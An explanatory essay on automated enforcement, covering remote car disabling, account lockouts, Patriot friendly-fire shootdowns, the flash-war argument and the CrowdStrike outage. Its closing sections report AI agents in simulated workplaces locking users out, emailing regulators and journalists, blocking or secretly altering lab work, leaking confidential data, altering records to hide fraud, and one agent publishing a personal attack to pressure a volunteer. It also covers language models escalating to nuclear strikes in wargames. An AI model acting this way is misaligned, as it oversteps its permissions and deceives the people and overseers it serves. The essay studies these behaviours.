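A starter-interrupt device lets a lender remotely stop a car from starting. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) describes American lenders using the devices within days of a missed payment. Before these devices, lenders usually waited until a borrower had missed at least two months of payments, because sending someone to take the car was expensive and risky. They often phoned the borrower first to negotiate.

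Physical repossession gives the borrower a legal way to object on the spot. A repossession agent may not "breach the peace", and courts in Connecticut and New York have held that taking a car over the owner's spoken protest can count as a breach. The lender must then go to court. When a lender disables a car remotely, the driver has nobody there to object to. One man said his lender had repeatedly disabled his car even when he was up to date with his $362 monthly payments. He could have shown an agent in his driveway the receipt, but with no agent there, he had to rig the starter with a screwdriver to get home.

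Lenders who finance phones can use software that locks the screen after a missed payment, usually leaving only emergency calls and a way to pay. But the borrower may need the phone to show that she has paid, to receive a code from her bank or to call the lender during working hours.

Crootof argues that this kind of remote interference can injure people physically and that the law will often leave them without compensation. The company discloses in the contract that it may disable the device, so the customer can't easily sue it for interfering with her property. Other clauses cap or exclude damages. The terms for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, for example, limited liability to $50. Suing over a defective product is difficult when the device did what its maker intended. In a negligence claim, the company can deny that it owed a duty to keep the device running and blame the injury on later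 events.

### A disabled car in an emergency

Crootof cites reports from 2014 of parents who could not take their children to an emergency room and of lenders disabling cars while they idled at an intersection. In a hypothetical case, a mother is four days late on a payment. At two in the morning, her son can't breathe and the car won't start. An ambulance takes 25 minutes when the drive would have taken ten, and the delay injures him permanently.

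The clause excluding damages might not protect the lender. According to Crootof, only three states in 2019 rejected all clauses limiting liability for future physical injury, but courts rarely upheld such limits for injuries from consumer goods, and most states did not let companies escape liability for gross negligence. The mother would find it harder to show that the lender owed her a working car and that disabling it caused the injury. The lender would argue that the illness caused the injury and that a repossessed car couldn't have taken the boy to hospital either.

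That last argument is good but incomplete. A family can see that a car is gone and arrange for a neighbour to help, but they may not know that a car has been disabled until someone turns the key. The mother's best complaint is therefore that the lender gave no warning and no way to start the car in an emergency, rather than that it disabled the car at all. A court might accept this, but she would have to pay for a lawsuit she might lose, which is enough to leave many such injuries uncompensated. Crootof proposes several changes to the law, including an implied warranty that any remote interference will be reasonable and a broader view of which injuries a company has caused.

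A 24-hour override would cost the lender little. Suppose the lender disables 10,000 cars a year, and in one case in 2,000, or five a year, somebody needs the car for an emergency within the first day. If every borrower used the override, whether or not they needed it, the lender would at worst lose a day's payment on each car. At $362 a month, that is about $12 a car and $120,000 a year, or $24,000 per emergency. The real cost would be much lower because the borrowers would still owe the money.

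A law California adopted in 2012 requires dealers who finance the cars they sell to warn a buyer several days before disabling a car, and again at least 48 hours before. It also gives the buyer a way to start the car for 24 hours in an emergency.

### What the tools are for, and what should stay on

The people who use these tools have serious reasons to. A lender that can disable a car may lend to someone it would otherwise refuse, and the loan may be worth the risk for a person who needs a car to get to work. Fewer repossessions also mean fewer confrontations in driveways. Crootof accepts both points, though she says only that companies may pass their savings on. Most of the car cases she describes come from one newspaper investigation, so they can't show whether borrowers as a group are better or worse off.

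The case for scanning photographs is stronger. In 2021 the American clearinghouse alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims. The total includes Mark's and Cassio's sons, but a child police find this way may have no other means of getting help. Suzanne Haney, who chairs a child-abuse council of the American Academy of Pediatrics, told The New York Times that she applauded Google's work. Mark's case is not a reason to stop reporting such images to the police, who cleared him. The lasting damage came from Google closing his whole account and refusing to reopen it afterwards.

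Advance notice works well for debts, since a borrower can't do much harm with a few days' warning, but someone suspected of abuse or fraud could use that time to delete evidence or move money. SSA could write to people before it publicly lists them as dead, but nearly all the letters would reach bereaved families, and payments to people who really had died would continue longer. A text message to the person's own phone might catch many of the errors and cause less distress.

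When notice has to come after the restriction, the person needs a way to appeal that doesn't depend on the blocked account. A company could accept appeals by post or at an office, and ask new customers for a contact address with a different provider. Police should have that address too. A separate channel is only a start, since Mark's appeals did reach Google. Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies online moderation, told The New York Times that companies need a "robust process" for clearing people and restoring their accounts.

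Some services should also stay on, whatever an automated system suspects. The NZ Herald reported that an Australian medical worker could no longer get messages about her work schedule or review her bank statements after Google locked her out over a video it had flagged as possible child exploitation. Google could stop a suspect from storing or sharing images but still let her receive text messages and email. A bank could keep an account open for wages, rent and food. The main objection is that criminals would use these minimum services too. A monthly limit near an ordinary wage would make such a bank account nearly useless for laundering large sums, but an innocent customer could still pay her rent and phone bill during the appeal.

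## Automatic weapons and the argument that they could start a war nobody chose

At the most severe end of interdiction, a missile or laser may destroy its target within a minute or so of a computer labelling it. Unlike the loss of a bank account, this cannot be reversed on appeal. Air defence is the best-documented case and the starting point for a larger fear, that the weapons of two rival states could react to each other so quickly that a small mistake grows into a war.

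### From a radar echo to a missile

The American Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects and follows an object, which gives the crew a "track". A computer classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and path with stored descriptions of threats. The system also sends a coded radio question, known as Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen in the control station, according to MIT Technology Review. If the battery fires, the interceptor tracks the target with its own radar and corrects its course.

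An operator who doubts the computer's label for an object can send the IFF query again, check whether the track fits a known flight route, ask headquarters what other radars see, or hold fire and watch, but all of these take time. Suppose a battery first classifies an object 60 km away and wants to hit it no closer than 15 km, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to get there. A ballistic missile flying at 1.5 km a second reaches the 15 km mark after 30 seconds, so the crew has 15 seconds to decide. A jet flying at 0.25 km a second takes three minutes, which leaves the crew 165 seconds. If the computer labels the jet a missile, the crew may believe it has only 15 seconds and skip the checks that would have revealed the mistake.

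### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The Patriot crew therefore saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

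Several independent safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the battery's crew had waited.

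Accounts of the accident often say that the battery was operating "autonomously". The British inquiry used the word to mean that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, and it was the crew who launched the missile. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. That explanation is correct but omits the broad criteria, the missing codes and the training, which the British inquiry counted as contributory factors.

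Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. This time the system had classified the plane as a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military investigation blamed operators at two Patriot batteries. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary didn't explain why the batteries had misidentified the jet. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules, so better discipline alone would not have prevented both accidents.

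The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. But coalition aircraft also made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one in 20,000 flights, but 18% of the 11 engagements US batteries made.

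The same ratio shows why silence was weak evidence of an enemy missile. Suppose enemy missiles never answer an IFF query and 5% of friendly aircraft fail to. With 4,000 friendly flights and one missile, the battery would get no answer from 200 of the flights and the missile. The Board said that the main IFF mode had performed "very poorly" in the war, and that this was no surprise because it had also done so in many exercises.

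Crews had also learned to trust the system. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had withered. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, that earlier operational tests had shown Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades didn't fully fix this, and the warnings never reached operator training. As engineers automated more of the work, crews went from operating the system to supervising it, but the Army kept training them in routine drills and often put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" a weapon for crews with so little training.

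Both the Board and Hawley wanted operators to have more control. This would probably have helped in 2003, when a battery faced a handful of missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft. In a heavy missile attack, the time an operator takes to decide could let a real missile through, and the Board accepted that such an attack would require the automatic design. How much the crew should trust the icon depends on what else is in the sky, which a fixed setting can't take into account.

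Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second, after its crew mistook the returning jets for anti-ship missiles. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, criticised the ship's training and its crew's poor grasp of where friendly aircraft were.

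### A laser, a balloon and El Paso's airport

Late on 10 February 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, banned flights below 18,000 feet around El Paso, Texas, for ten days. It lifted the ban about eight hours later. By then, the ban had forced medical evacuation flights to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, according to NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026).

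The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said the government had responded to a Mexican cartel's drone. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, since such drones cross the border all the time and the FAA doesn't normally close airports over them. *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) cited several government and airline sources who gave a different account. They said the Pentagon wanted to use a high-energy laser against drones near the airport before a safety meeting with the FAA on 20 February. The ten-day ban would have run until the day after that meeting. *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (HPPR, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported much the same, citing three sources.

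Neither report established whether anyone had fired the laser. NPR's source said that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had already fired it earlier that week with the Pentagon's permission, and that the supposed cartel drone now appeared to be a party balloon. CBS News' *Airspace closure followed spat over drone-related tests and party balloon shoot-down* also cited sources who said the target was a balloon, though one official told CBS that the technology had disabled at least one real cartel drone. By April, the Associated Press was stating as fact, in a story carried by WTOP News, *FAA says proper use of anti-drone lasers that prompted Texas airspace closures* (2026), that the closure had followed another agency's use of the laser without notifying the FAA.

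The link between the laser and the closure is therefore well supported. The balloon story rests on anonymous sources, although two newsrooms reported it. Airline officials also thought the FAA was worried about government drones flying outside their usual paths, so the laser may not have been the only reason for the closure. In June a congressman from New Mexico was still pressing for an official report (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

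CBS News reported that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, himself decided to close the airport, without telling the White House, the Pentagon or Homeland Security. No automatic system closed it. The closure was also not unintended escalation, because Bedford used the restriction for its real purpose, to keep planes away from a risk he couldn't assess. If the sources are right, the balloon was a false match.

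A clearer false match came on 26 February, when the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to CBP. *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reported that the FAA then closed more airspace around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles south-east of El Paso. As in the Tornado case, two friendly organisations were operating in the same airspace without shared information about what was flying there.

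The Pentagon and the FAA tested anti-drone lasers together in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). After the tests, the FAA found in April that the lasers were safe for air traffic when used properly. It signed an agreement with the Pentagon on precautions but didn't publish them. By September, the Army said its border laser had destroyed 11 aircraft and cut drone activity by 75% (Ryan, 2026, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*). Neither number measures how often the operators identified their targets correctly.

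### The argument for a "flash war"

In all these cases the harm stopped after one or two shots, because the victims were on the same side and had no reason to shoot back. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, one of the co-authors of *A Stable Nuclear Future*, is the best-known proponent of the view that it might not stop between enemies. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) he warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the sudden stock market falls known as flash crashes. The argument has four premises:

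1. Rival states field automatic systems that react to each other's actions.
2. These systems react faster than people can judge what is happening.
3. When a signal is uncertain, the response is stronger than the action that prompted it.
4. No authority over both sides can pause them.

Suppose a naval drone strays towards a rival's ship. The ship's defences classify it as an attacker and destroy it. The drone owner's system treats the loss as the start of an attack and fires at the ship's radar. The rival's coastal batteries detect that launch and fire at the launch site. Every system has followed its own rules, and weapons have fired three times before any officer asks what happened.

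The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* explains why an automated system might choose a more aggressive response. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting aggressively whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. A program built to win the next engagement could follow the same logic and start a wider war. The article adds that keeping people involved might not help. If an alert says that Russian tanks are crossing into Poland or Lithuania and offers three responses, a commander with only a few minutes to decide may simply approve one.

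*A Stable Nuclear Future* separates two ways this can happen. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never meant to do, for example because of a malfunction. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose without knowing that the other side will see the act as crossing a line. A flash war could involve both. The stray drone would be an accident, but the state that ordered it destroyed would be acting deliberately, without foreseeing how the other side would interpret the order.

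### The crash of 6 May 2010

The argument is modeled on what happened in the American stock market on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. According to a joint report that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published that September, prices were already falling when a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though there were few new buyers.

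In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Dow Jones index, already down about 300 points that day, lost roughly 600 more in five minutes. Then the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and within about 20 minutes the index regained most of the 600 points.

The official report started its account with the investor's selling program, and high-frequency traders made the fall worse. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says instead that the index fell more than 9% in five minutes and that investigators found high-frequency algorithms were the primary cause, but about a third of that fall came before the five minutes. The difference matters little for the analogy, because a rule that looked harmless alone still combined badly with other rules.

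Other differences between markets and weapons matter more. Every trade changed a price that all the other programs were monitoring, so each program's response became input for the others. Weapons have no equivalent of that shared price. A missile battery in Kuwait doesn't react to an engagement it can't detect, and the poor connections that led to the Tornado's loss would also slow a chain reaction. Trading programs can trade thousands of times a second at almost no cost, whereas a battery has to reload. When prices fell too far in 2010, investors could make money by buying, which pushed prices back up, but a country that looks weak after a mistaken exchange of fire may attract further attacks.

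Some differences therefore make a flash war less likely than a flash crash, and others would make it worse if it began. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Still, the crash shows that automatic systems can cause a fast collapse that none of their owners wanted, even in a closely regulated market with excellent data.

### Do rival weapons react to each other?

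Automatic defences already react to incoming weapons, so part of the first premise is clearly true. But a chain of escalation also requires one side's reaction to trigger a reaction on the other side, which must then trigger another. As with account freezes, the exchange dies out if each engagement triggers fewer than one more on average. A Patriot missile that destroys an incoming rocket usually triggers none, because it doesn't threaten anything on the other side's territory. The danger comes from systems that automatically fire back at the launcher or retaliate for a lost drone. States have reasons to build these, but there is no public case of two rivals' automatic systems escalating against each other in this way.

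The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that such systems will take over war as a whole. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* he argues that artificial intelligence works well in business because companies have plenty of data and broadly agree on what they want. War lacks both conditions, because wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies deceive each other, and even people on the same side argue about the goal. He expects armies to automate mainly where their institutions have already made a problem stable and well defined, such as in logistics and administration. Lindsay also recalls that the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel on President Reagan's planned missile shield because Parnas thought nobody could write reliable software for a battle that couldn't be rehearsed.

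Lindsay's argument is more about the conditions of war than the skill of any particular program, so recent progress in AI doesn't refute it. It is persuasive against the idea of a computer that runs a whole war, but many narrow systems, each doing a well-defined job such as shooting at whatever approaches, could be enough to cause a flash war. Patriot was automated for that kind of job, and it still failed when there were many friendly aircraft in the sky.

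Michael Horowitz gives another reason for calm in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He expects militaries to be slow to automate decisions that could start a war, because they want their weapons to work, test them strictly and dislike limiting their leaders' choices. He also admits that there is too little evidence to settle the question empirically. Patriot's history seriously weakens his argument. The Army wanted Patriot to work, and its tests found the misclassification problem, but the faults remained until three people had been killed. Institutions do slow the automation of leaders' decisions about war, but they seem much less reliable at noticing when a crew lower down has stopped exercising judgment.

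### Would people have time to judge?

The second premise is strong for a single engagement. The Tornado's crew died because of a decision made in about a minute. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence operator mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. According to an Iranian commander, the operator couldn't reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide.

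Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a human supervisor may be formally able to intervene but too slow to do so, as in high-frequency trading, or unable to tell that anything is wrong. Their paper is philosophical and has no new data, but the inquiries into the Patriot missile system support their point.

A war usually involves more than engagements, though. Governments have to move troops, choose targets and decide what they want, which still takes hours or days. A fast exchange at sea could be over before either government knew about it, and both could then decide to stop fighting. The exchange could become a war without their decision only if the automatic systems had permission to widen it. The more realistic danger may be that speed changes what leaders permit in advance. Horowitz describes how a state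 that fears losing a conventional war within hours might let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch on a warning alone. A false warning could then lead to a war nobody chose, although people had chosen the policy that allowed it.

### Does doubt lead to a stronger response?

The evidence is weakest for the third premise. In real crises, people have more often responded to uncertain or accidental acts with restraint. *A Stable Nuclear Future* found no known case of an accidental war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system gave a false warning of American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a malfunction. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard, during a period of open fighting between the two navies. Iran protested and went to court, and the following month a ceasefire ended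 its war with Iraq. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear power. The missile killed nobody, and Pakistan demanded an explanation but didn't fire back.

A record without wars is only partly reassuring. Suppose historians agreed on 30 incidents that could have started a war, none of which did. If each had carried a 10% risk, the chance of getting through all 30 without a war would be about 4%. The record therefore makes a risk much above 10% unlikely, but it can't rule out a risk of 2% or 5% per incident, which would be frightening if automatic systems made incidents more frequent.

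Defenders of the flash war argument have a better reply, which is that a person decided how to respond in every one of these cases, and most had hours or days. Petrov had only minutes, but he was free to doubt the machine. The cases show that people hold back, and the defenders' worry is that automatic systems would respond instead. This is a fair point, but the premise is still untested, because no historical case shows what a rival's automatic system would have done.

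Researchers have tried to fill the gap with wargames. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had experts play out a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides used autonomous forces. In the game, the speed of those forces led to inadvertent escalation. But the players knew it was a game, and the designers had decided how the machines would behave, so this single result shows one way escalation could happen but is little evidence of how likely it is.

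More recent studies put language models, the programs behind chatbots, in the role of decision-makers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model run eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from waiting to a nuclear attack. All five models they tested escalated in some runs, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which nobody could sensibly use to make real decisions.

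Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made a more useful comparison in *Human vs. Machine* because they had a human baseline. They gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to simulated teams run by OpenAI models. The two groups agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers changed with the researchers' instructions.

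Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked counter-threats more often than retreats, and no model ever surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more when it faced a deadline, which fits the idea that time pressure is dangerous.

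These results are the best support for the third premise, and they are disturbing for anyone who plans to ask a chatbot for military advice. But they are weak evidence about how automatic weapons behave. The models took turns, read descriptions in prose and chose from a ladder of options that included nuclear strikes, and they may have responded as if the exercise were fiction. Laboratories have since released newer models, which could behave differently. A Patriot battery applies fixed criteria to a radar track and doesn't reason about credibility, so a language model's tendency to make counter-threats is little evidence of what the battery would do. A better test would connect realistic models of two rivals' actual systems, feed them false alarms and measure how often one engagement leads to another. If armed forces have run such a test, they have not published the results.

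### Could anyone stop both sides?

The fourth premise is mostly true. The futures exchange could pause every trader at once because they all traded on its system, but rival armies share no such system. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty under which automatic weapons on both sides would pause when a measure of escalation rose too quickly. It concedes that an aggressor might seize something while staying below the limit. Trust is a bigger obstacle, because a state under fire would have to believe that the enemy's weapons had also stopped, and each side would gain by keeping some of its own running.

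Even without a shared authority, each government can order its own forces to cease fire, and if escalation needs both sides to keep responding, one side's restraint may be enough to end it. Rivals also limit their conflicts in practice. Lindsay points out that even the world wars involved some cooperation between enemies. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and Horowitz suggests a similar agreement for incidents with autonomous weapons, so that each side could quickly tell the other that a machine had malfunctioned. This wouldn't help in the first ten seconds of an incident, but it could matter a great deal in the next hour, when the two governments are deciding whether the incident was an attack.

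All of this works best between states that can delay a response. A country confident that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike can absorb a mistaken attack, investigate and respond later. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a country that expects to lose those forces has a reason to automate its warning systems and its response. It would also be the least willing to switch off that automation in a crisis, when a false alarm would do the most harm.

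## Whether many enforcement chains could fail at once

Most of the failures described so far reached one organisation's customers or a small group of people. A much worse case would be a single fault that made banks, police forces, landlords and border agencies all restrict innocent people in the same week. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

1. Many enforcement chains share suppliers, data or models.
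2. A fault in a shared part can appear everywhere at the same time.
3. AI agents are gaining authority to restrict or report people.
4. The harm spreads faster than anyone can intervene.
5. The fallbacks people would need, such as cash and paper records, have withered.

If all five premises are true, one fault could cut a large part of a society off from its money, homes and transport before anyone could repair it. Unlike a flash war, this would not require an enemy whose systems fire back. But the conclusion is less certain than any single premise. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all five were true.

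*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides a crisis into four steps: the event that starts it, its spread, the failure to intervene and the failure to recover. Each step needs its own evidence, because showing that a fault can spread doesn't show that nobody could stop it. The paper is conceptual and estimates no probabilities, so it helps organise the argument but adds little evidence for it.

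Several systems can fail in a cascade, in which one failure causes the next, or in a common-cause failure, in which they fail together because they share a weakness. The Thai and Indian account freezes were cascades that followed payments from one account to another. A common-cause failure can affect victims who have no connection to each other, so limiting how many layers of payments a bank traces would not contain it.

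Suppose 20 agencies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. Together they average one failure every five days, whether or not they share any parts. If the failures are independent, two or more agencies fail on about 1.7% of days, and all 20 almost never fail on the same day. If one shared part causes every failure, all 20 agencies fail together on about one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. An agency that studied only its own record would see the same 1% daily failure rate in both cases.

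### What enforcement chains share

The evidence that many enforcement chains could fail at once is strongest for shared data. Many organisations act on the same death records from the Social Security Administration, the same FBI licence plate entries and, in India, the same fraud platform. It is much less clear how many agencies depend on the same software supplier or AI model.

Organisations that share data still make their own decisions, which limits the damage. Roseville's police, for example, check a plate alert much more thoroughly than Plymouth's did. But differences in one part of a chain can make it harder to notice that another part is shared. If two cities buy cameras from different companies but check plates against the same list, an error in the list affects drivers in both.

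Most errors in shared data also affect one person at a time. SSA's false death entries, for example, mostly come from separate mistakes. A mass failure would need one fault that changed many records, or changed the rule for reading them. SSA's listing of living immigrants as dead was deliberate, but it shows that thousands of false entries can enter such a list at once.

### The CrowdStrike outage

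The clearest example of a shared part failing everywhere comes from outside enforcement. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The company sends configuration files several times a day to keep up with new attacks, and customers' machines install them automatically, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike outlines just what went wrong with its update*.

On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed Windows. The Hacker News (2024) traced the crash to an input mismatch. The file required 21 values, but the software supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read a value that wasn't there. CrowdStrike called the cause a "confluence" of shortcomings, since its checks had also failed to catch the mismatch. Many machines restarted, loaded the file and crashed again.

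CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The outage still disrupted hospitals and airlines, because organisations that run important services tend to buy such software.

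The outage shows how widely a fault in shared software can spread, but it did not involve enforcement. Patients and passengers lost services because computers stopped working, not because Falcon flagged them or ordered a restriction. In many enforcement chains, a crash like this would reduce coercion, since a plate reader that is down sends no alerts. The exceptions are systems that refuse everyone unless a computer approves, such as electronic border gates.

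A shared part would usually restrict large numbers of people wrongly only if it kept running and gave wrong answers. Wells Fargo's faulty fraud filter ran this way for about five years. Such a fault is harder to notice than a crash, because each wrongful freeze looks normal to the staff who handle it. The filter belonged to one bank, however, and the CrowdStrike file reached thousands of organisations but restricted nobody. A society-wide failure would have to combine the filter's wrongful restrictions with the CrowdStrike file's reach.

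Differences between systems make it less likely that many chains will fail at once. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, the file did not affect computers running Linux or macOS, and most Windows machines didn't run Falcon. Suppliers can also release updates in stages, as CrowdStrike promised to do after its outage. If it had sent the file to 1% of customers first and waited for problems, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines. Staging works less well for a fault that shows only after weeks of complaints. Still, these differences are a strong reason to expect that a large failure would hit one bank, one supplier's customers or one country's database and leave the rest working.

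### AI agents that restrict or report people

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a computer's command line, to carry out a task in several steps. Unlike a fraud filter, which flags only what it was built to detect, an agent can treat anything it reads as a reason to act, so it might start an enforcement chain that nobody designed.

In May 2025 Anthropic published tests of its model Claude Opus 4 in simulated workplaces where the model's users were doing something seriously wrong. When testers gave the model a command line and instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly", it frequently locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement.

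In one test, the model managed information for a fictional drug company and found a plan to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. Its instructions were to follow its conscience even when this conflicted with routine procedures. While answering a loosely related question, it emailed two government offices, copying the financial regulator and a news organisation, before the user could step in. The lockouts in these tests restricted access, while an email like this could lead to a raid or an arrest. Anthropic thought such reporting was perhaps appropriate in principle, but warned that it could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information.

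Anthropic also ran an automated classifier over 414 test conversations for each model to find surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 such cases for Claude Opus 4, or 14%, compared with 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. The gap between 58 and 45 could easily be due to chance. The counts include actions other than reports and lockouts. Testers also wrote many of the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so 14% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

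Agents that report real fraud may do some good, so it matters whether they can tell fraud from innocent conduct. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they can. Petri is a tool in which one AI model simulates a workplace to test another, and it was released with results for 14 models. In a case study on whistleblowing, the researchers gave agents routine work, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and placed signs of wrongdoing deep in the files. They gave the agents ordinary goals, such as protecting shareholders' interests, and did not tell them to act boldly.

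In some versions the company was doing nothing wrong, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. The files included a statement that the water was safe, but also messages about keeping the matter "under wraps". Models sometimes tried to report the company anyway, though less often than when the wrongdoing was real. Anthropic took this as evidence that the models respond partly to how much a situation resembles a story about a scandal.

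Agents that were supposed to report back to a person usually told that person about the problem. Those working alone towards a goal that clashed with the wrongdoing were much more likely to act, and they contacted outside authorities only when the company's leaders were clearly implicated. An employer can therefore reduce the risk by giving an agent someone to report to.

The base rate matters here, as it did for plate alerts. Suppose 100 in a million sets of documents contain evidence of a serious crime. If agents report half of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, fewer than one report in 20 would be right.

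### What newer models do

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran newer models 20 times each through several invented workplaces. In one, an agent at an AI laboratory had already raised ethical objections to an experiment the laboratory was about to run. In 88 of 240 runs across 12 models, the agent blocked or altered the work without permission but told the team. The figure ranged from two runs in 20 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro also interfered secretly in 11 of its 20 runs.

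Reporting to outsiders was much rarer. In another scenario, an agent discovered that its company was publishing a misleading safety result, and the company's leaders told the agent to drop the matter. Agents sent confidential information outside the company without permission in nine of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times, six other models once each, and six never. Each model had only 20 runs, so a model with no such cases could still have a true rate of around 15%.

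A third scenario shows how inconsistent one model can be. GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a company founder who had paid himself $35,000 and was hiding it from investors. In 13 of 20 runs, it created or changed company records in ways that could conceal the evidence. In another run, it told a lawyer about the payment and, after the founder had ordered it to stop, warned the investors not to rely on his figures. OpenAI's rules for its models prohibit both kinds of behaviour, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", and require the model to refuse to help instead.

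These results can't show whether models have improved since 2025, because the scenarios differ. Anthropic's own assessments are fairly reassuring. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. These assessments cover many kinds of behaviour at once, so an employer can't use them to estimate how often an agent would lock out a user or contact the police.

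All these experiments are simulations, and Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures. Some models also wrote that they might be in a test. There has been at least one real case, which the same researchers mention. After a volunteer rejected code from an agent using the name MJ Rathbun, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was a single agent with no official power. An agent can restrict people on a large scale only if a bank, employer or government gives it the means, and police who receive an email from an agent don't have to act on it.

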